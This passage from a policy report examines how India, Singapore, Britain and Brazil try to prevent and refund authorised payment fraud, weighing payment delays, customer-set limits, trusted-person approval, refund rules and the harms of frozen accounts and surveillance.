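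The only large figures are for a related warning, the telecoms department's Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, which rates phone numbers by their suspected links to fraud. AMLEGALS cites a government claim that the indicator prevented about 6.6 billion rupees of losses in six months. By September 2026, the department put the total at more than 50 billion rupees, according to Indiablooms' *Financial Fraud Risk Indicator prevents suspected cyber fraud transactions* (2026).

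The larger total counts suspected fraud, so it includes legitimate payments that banks blocked by mistake, such as a tenant's rent, and scams that banks stopped but whose victims then paid by another route. To judge the indicator, outsiders would need to know how many of the blocked payments were legitimate.

As with liveness checks, false alarms could easily outnumber real frauds. UPI handles about 660 million payments a day, and roughly one in 150,000 is reported as fraud. Suppose a warning system caught 90 per cent of those frauds and wrongly flagged only one genuine payment in 1,000. It would catch about 4,000 frauds a day and flag about 660,000 genuine payments, so only about one warning in 170 would be right. A bank could reasonably respond by questioning the customer or briefly delaying the payment, but not by freezing the account.

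### How a delay changes what a bank can save

RBI's April paper proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of more than 10,000 rupees to people and small firms. The payer's bank would set the money aside, and the payer could cancel for any reason within the hour. Merchant and recurring payments would still go through immediately. Transfers above 10,000 rupees made up about 45 per cent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 per cent of the money lost, so the delay would have covered nearly all the losses without delaying smaller payments.

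How much a delay saves depends on how soon somebody raises the alarm. For illustration, suppose a victim sends 300,000 rupees to a mule account, and thieves move out 6,000 rupees a minute from the moment the money arrives. The amount the banks can still save is:

> 300,000 − 6,000 × (minutes until the alarm − minutes of delay)

The result cannot fall below zero or exceed 300,000. The table assumes that the banks act as soon as they receive the alarm.

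| Delay | Saved if the alarm comes after 50 minutes (rupees) | Saved if it comes after 3 hours (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 180,000 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 300,000 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 300,000 | 300,000 |

A one-hour delay would therefore help someone who hangs up, calls her son and learns that he isn't in hospital. It would help much less in a long digital arrest. RBI argues that a delay breaks the scammer's psychological control, but this is doubtful if the scammer stays on the line throughout.

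Scammers could also get around the delay. RBI's proposal let customers exempt an urgent payment or a chosen recipient, and the paper acknowledges that a scammer could talk a victim into doing this. A scammer could also avoid the delay by asking for 31 payments of just under 10,000 rupees each, unless the bank also applied it to the day's total.

Singapore's delay is longer but applies in fewer situations. According to RBI's paper, banks there must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky actions, such as activating digital banking on a new device, resetting important login details or paying a new recipient for the first time. During that period, the bank may limit or suspend outgoing payments.

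The 12-hour wait should be particularly useful against account takeover, because a deepfake can't shorten it. Vietnam also treats a new device as a warning sign, but its banks respond with a biometric check, which a good enough deepfake might pass. The wait helps only if the real customer receives an alert during it, so the bank should send one to the old device as well as the new one.

British banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This spares most honest customers any delay. However, the protection depends on the bank recognising a scam, whereas a fixed delay protects customers even when the bank has noticed nothing.

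### India's move to voluntary controls

RBI dropped the compulsory one-hour delay in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Its new draft rules rely mainly on controls that customers choose. MK reports in *RBI draft* that RBI is accepting comments until 14 December and plans to bring most of the rules into force on 1 July 2027.

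Under the draft, customers could cap the size of a single payment, the total sent to one recipient or the total sent in a day, and could turn off a payment channel entirely or at certain hours. These limits would override any higher limit set by the bank. A daily cap would limit the loss from a theft split into many small payments.

Customers could also nominate a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount they choose. If that person did not approve within an hour, the bank would cancel the payment. In April RBI had proposed making this compulsory for people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities, for transfers above 50,000 rupees. Such transfers account for about 92 per cent of reported losses by value.

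Having a trusted person approve payments is probably the best of these ideas for digital arrest, because the scammer would also have to convince someone outside the call. But the draft makes the scheme voluntary and excludes UPI transfers, so a scammer could ask for a UPI payment instead. The scheme also gives a relative or friend a veto over someone else's money, a drawback RBI acknowledged. This could make matters worse for an older person whose family is already taking her money.

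The draft's "stop switch" would block all new payments a customer starts, new payment mandates, and the registration of her account on other UPI apps. According to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly*, recurring payments and certain bank debits would continue. The switch is useful to someone who has lost her phone or seen a strange login, but not to someone who believes a scam caller, because she has no reason to use it.

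Turning the switch off would require authentication at least as strong as turning it on, which may be too weak a rule. A frightened customer needs to be able to turn it on quickly, perhaps with only a passcode, but an impostor who receives her passcodes could then turn it off just as easily. RBI's April paper suggested requiring relatively stringent checks or a branch visit to turn it off, which would be safer.

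That paper also proposed limiting the amount an account could receive to 2.5 million rupees a year, unless the customer had shown a genuine need for more. The bank would hold anything above the limit and return it to the sender if the customer could not justify it within 30 days. Such a limit would make each mule account less useful, but the proposed figure looks high, and banks could set a lower one. The Spandana thieves sent an average of about 950,000 rupees to each account, so a new account could have received that much without reaching the limit.

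### Who bears the loss

If none of this stops the payment, the United Kingdom makes payment firms refund most victims of authorised payment fraud, even if the firms did nothing wrong. This rule replaced a voluntary code in October 2024 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund, according to FF News. This gives the receiving bank a direct reason to find mule accounts, because without such a rule it may lose nothing when one of its customers receives stolen money.

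Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, makes a company pay only if it failed to meet a specified duty. Investigators look first at the bank, whose duties include the cooling-off period and alerts about risky actions. If the bank met its duties, they look at the telecoms company, which must block certain scam texts. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

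Singapore's framework covers phishing in which a victim enters her login details on a fake website and a criminal uses them. It excludes payments that victims make themselves, so a victim of digital arrest would have no claim under it, though she probably would under the British rule.

Brazil's Pix return mechanism, introduced in 2021, takes stolen money back from the account that received it. The victim has 80 days to complain. The receiving institution then blocks whatever is left in the account, and returns it if it and the victim's institution agree there was fraud. The institutions do not have to make up any shortfall. Thieves could defeat the original version by passing the money on quickly, so since February 2026 institutions have also had to trace it through later accounts. The mechanism doesn't cover commercial disputes or payments sent to the wrong person by mistake.

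India's new rules, which RBI (2026) announced in June, combine parts of these approaches and take effect on 1 January 2027. A customer bears no loss if her bank was negligent. The same applies if a third party's security failed and she reports the fraud within five days, according to Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions*. If she was negligent herself, she bears everything lost before she reported the fraud.

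| Scheme | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving firms, half each | £85,000 cap; no international payments |
| Singapore | The bank or telecoms company that failed in a duty | No payments that victims make themselves |
| Brazil | The account that received the money | Only money that institutions can still block |
| India, from January 2027 | The bank if negligent; RBI and banks share the cost of small claims | Small claims only up to a 50,000-rupee loss |

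India's compensation scheme for small losses pays 85 per cent of the loss, up to a maximum payment of 25,000 rupees. Probe42's *RBI* adds that RBI, the customer's bank and sometimes the recipient's bank share the cost. Someone who lost 50,000 rupees could receive half, but someone who lost 60,000 would get nothing from this scheme. The average victim of digital arrest loses far more than that and would have to show that their bank was negligent.

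The new rules do at least cover such victims, because they treat a payment made under coercion or duress as fraudulent. Fox Mandal's summary doesn't mention payments that customers make willingly because someone has lied to them about an investment. If the rules exclude those, they leave out the most costly kind of cyber fraud in India.

The definition of negligence therefore matters. RBI's November draft would widen it to include slow responses to complaints, employee collusion, and failure to block a channel after repeated failed logins, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). The newspaper's list does not include failure to notice an out-of-character payment. India's Supreme Court has pressed banks to identify and suspend such payments, and to compensate victims when poor checks contribute to a loss. These measures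 would help the woman in the example more than anything on the list.

### What happened in the United Kingdom

British victims recovered £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88 per cent of the money lost in claims that the refund scheme covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). Before the scheme became compulsory, victims recovered about 60 per cent of their losses, and the rates at the best and worst of the 14 largest banking groups differed by 61 percentage points (Payment Expert, 2026). The PSR warns that older industry figures are not directly comparable because they cover a different set of payments.

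Many people who claim still get nothing, because only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were in scope. FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed* confirms the £85,000 cap on reimbursement, and firms may deduct £100 from a claim. An independent review by Frontier Economics found that reimbursement across all claims, in or out of scope, had risen from 54 to 65 per cent.

The main objection is that refunds move the loss to banks while criminals keep the money. In Payment Expert (2026), Silvija Krupena of the financial crime company RedCompass Labs called the scheme "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". But Frontier's review, published five months later, estimated that the policy had cut losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams, according to PSR. After counting the firms' extra costs, Frontier put the short-term net benefit at £17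 million to £29 million.

Frontier's result is encouraging, but it depends on an estimate of how much fraud there would have been without the policy. PSR also points out that the firms with the most fraud improved most, and takes this as a sign that the incentives work. That may be right, but firms with unusually bad figures one year often improve the next anyway.

Customers might also take less care if they expect a refund. PSR reports that firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care. This is weak evidence that customers are careful, because the rate also depends on how strictly firms judge them. Frontier found no sign of reckless behaviour, and FF News cites research in which refunded victims reported feeling more vigilant afterwards.

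India's scheme makes victims bear at least 15 per cent of a loss, which should discourage carelessness and invented claims. It also leaves a poor family without money it may need that week. Checking whether the claimant has any connection with the account that received the money might be a better protection against invented claims.

Small payment firms might also struggle to pay for refunds. Which?, the consumer group that campaigned for the British rules, says in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that there is no evidence of firms leaving the market, and PSR agrees. India has chosen to subsidise compensation at first. In its March draft, RBI said it would review the arrangement after a year with the aim of increasing the banks' share, according to Lokmat Times' *RBI issues draft review framework to safeguard fraudulent digital transactions*. Banks will have less incentive to prevent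 fraud while RBI pays part of the compensation.

### Blocked payments, frozen accounts and surveillance

All these measures can hurt innocent people. A delay may hold up a deposit that a family needs to pay a doctor that night. Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* raised questions about convenience and autonomy in response to RBI's April proposals. Exempting familiar recipients would address much of this objection, because most people's regular transfers go to the same few accounts. First payments to a recipient would still be slower, and some are emergencies.

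Freezing an account can do more damage. Suppose a man uses stolen money to buy a phone from an innocent shopkeeper. NPCI's tracing model could correctly follow the money to the shopkeeper, and his bank might then freeze his account, leaving him unable to pay his suppliers or staff. If the bank shared its suspicion, other banks might refuse him an account.

A bank can reduce this harm by freezing only the disputed sum, telling the customer why, and giving them a quick way to reach an employee who can release it. If a warning was wrong, the correction must also reach every bank that received it. RBI's proposed ceiling on incoming money partly follows this approach because it would hold only the excess. But 30 days is a long time for a small business to wait for money it needs to pay wages.

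Shared warnings also require somebody to collect records of who pays whom. These records can reveal a person's illness, religion or political sympathies, and a central store of them would be a valuable target for an intruder like the one in Mexico. The finance minister's July statement did not say how long the new corporation may keep the records or who else may use them.

Banks and payment networks already hold these records, but combining them lets one organisation see a person's entire financial life. The corporation could send a bank a risk score rather than the payments behind it, and delete old records on a fixed schedule. A law should also prevent other agencies from using the system for unrelated purposes. Even then, people would need a way to challenge a bad score, so someone must be able to explain it.

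### Which defences depend on whether the criminal used AI

Most of these measures work the same way whether the caller is a human impostor in uniform or a deepfake. A daily limit caps the number of rupees transferred, and a refund rule depends on whether someone deceived or coerced the customer. MuleHunter.AI examines the account that receives the money, which a thief needs whatever method he used. A better video tool might defeat a deepfake detector, but it won't stop any of these measures from working. Banks can also adopt them without knowing what share of fraud involves AI.

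AI could still weaken some of these defenses. Keeping a victim talking through a one-hour delay takes a human scammer an hour, but conversational software could do it with hundreds of victims at once. Longer delays would make this harder. Scammers can also use a program to send test payments and find out which mule accounts the banks have flagged, so banks should avoid revealing whether a payment failed because of a warning about the recipient.

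Confirmation calls are the most exposed of the payment defenses. If a criminal has replaced the phone number on a customer's bank record with his own, a bank employee who calls to check a large transfer will reach the criminal, who may be able to answer in a copy of the customer's voice. The bank should instead ask the customer to confirm at a branch or through a device she registered earlier, and hold the money until she replies.
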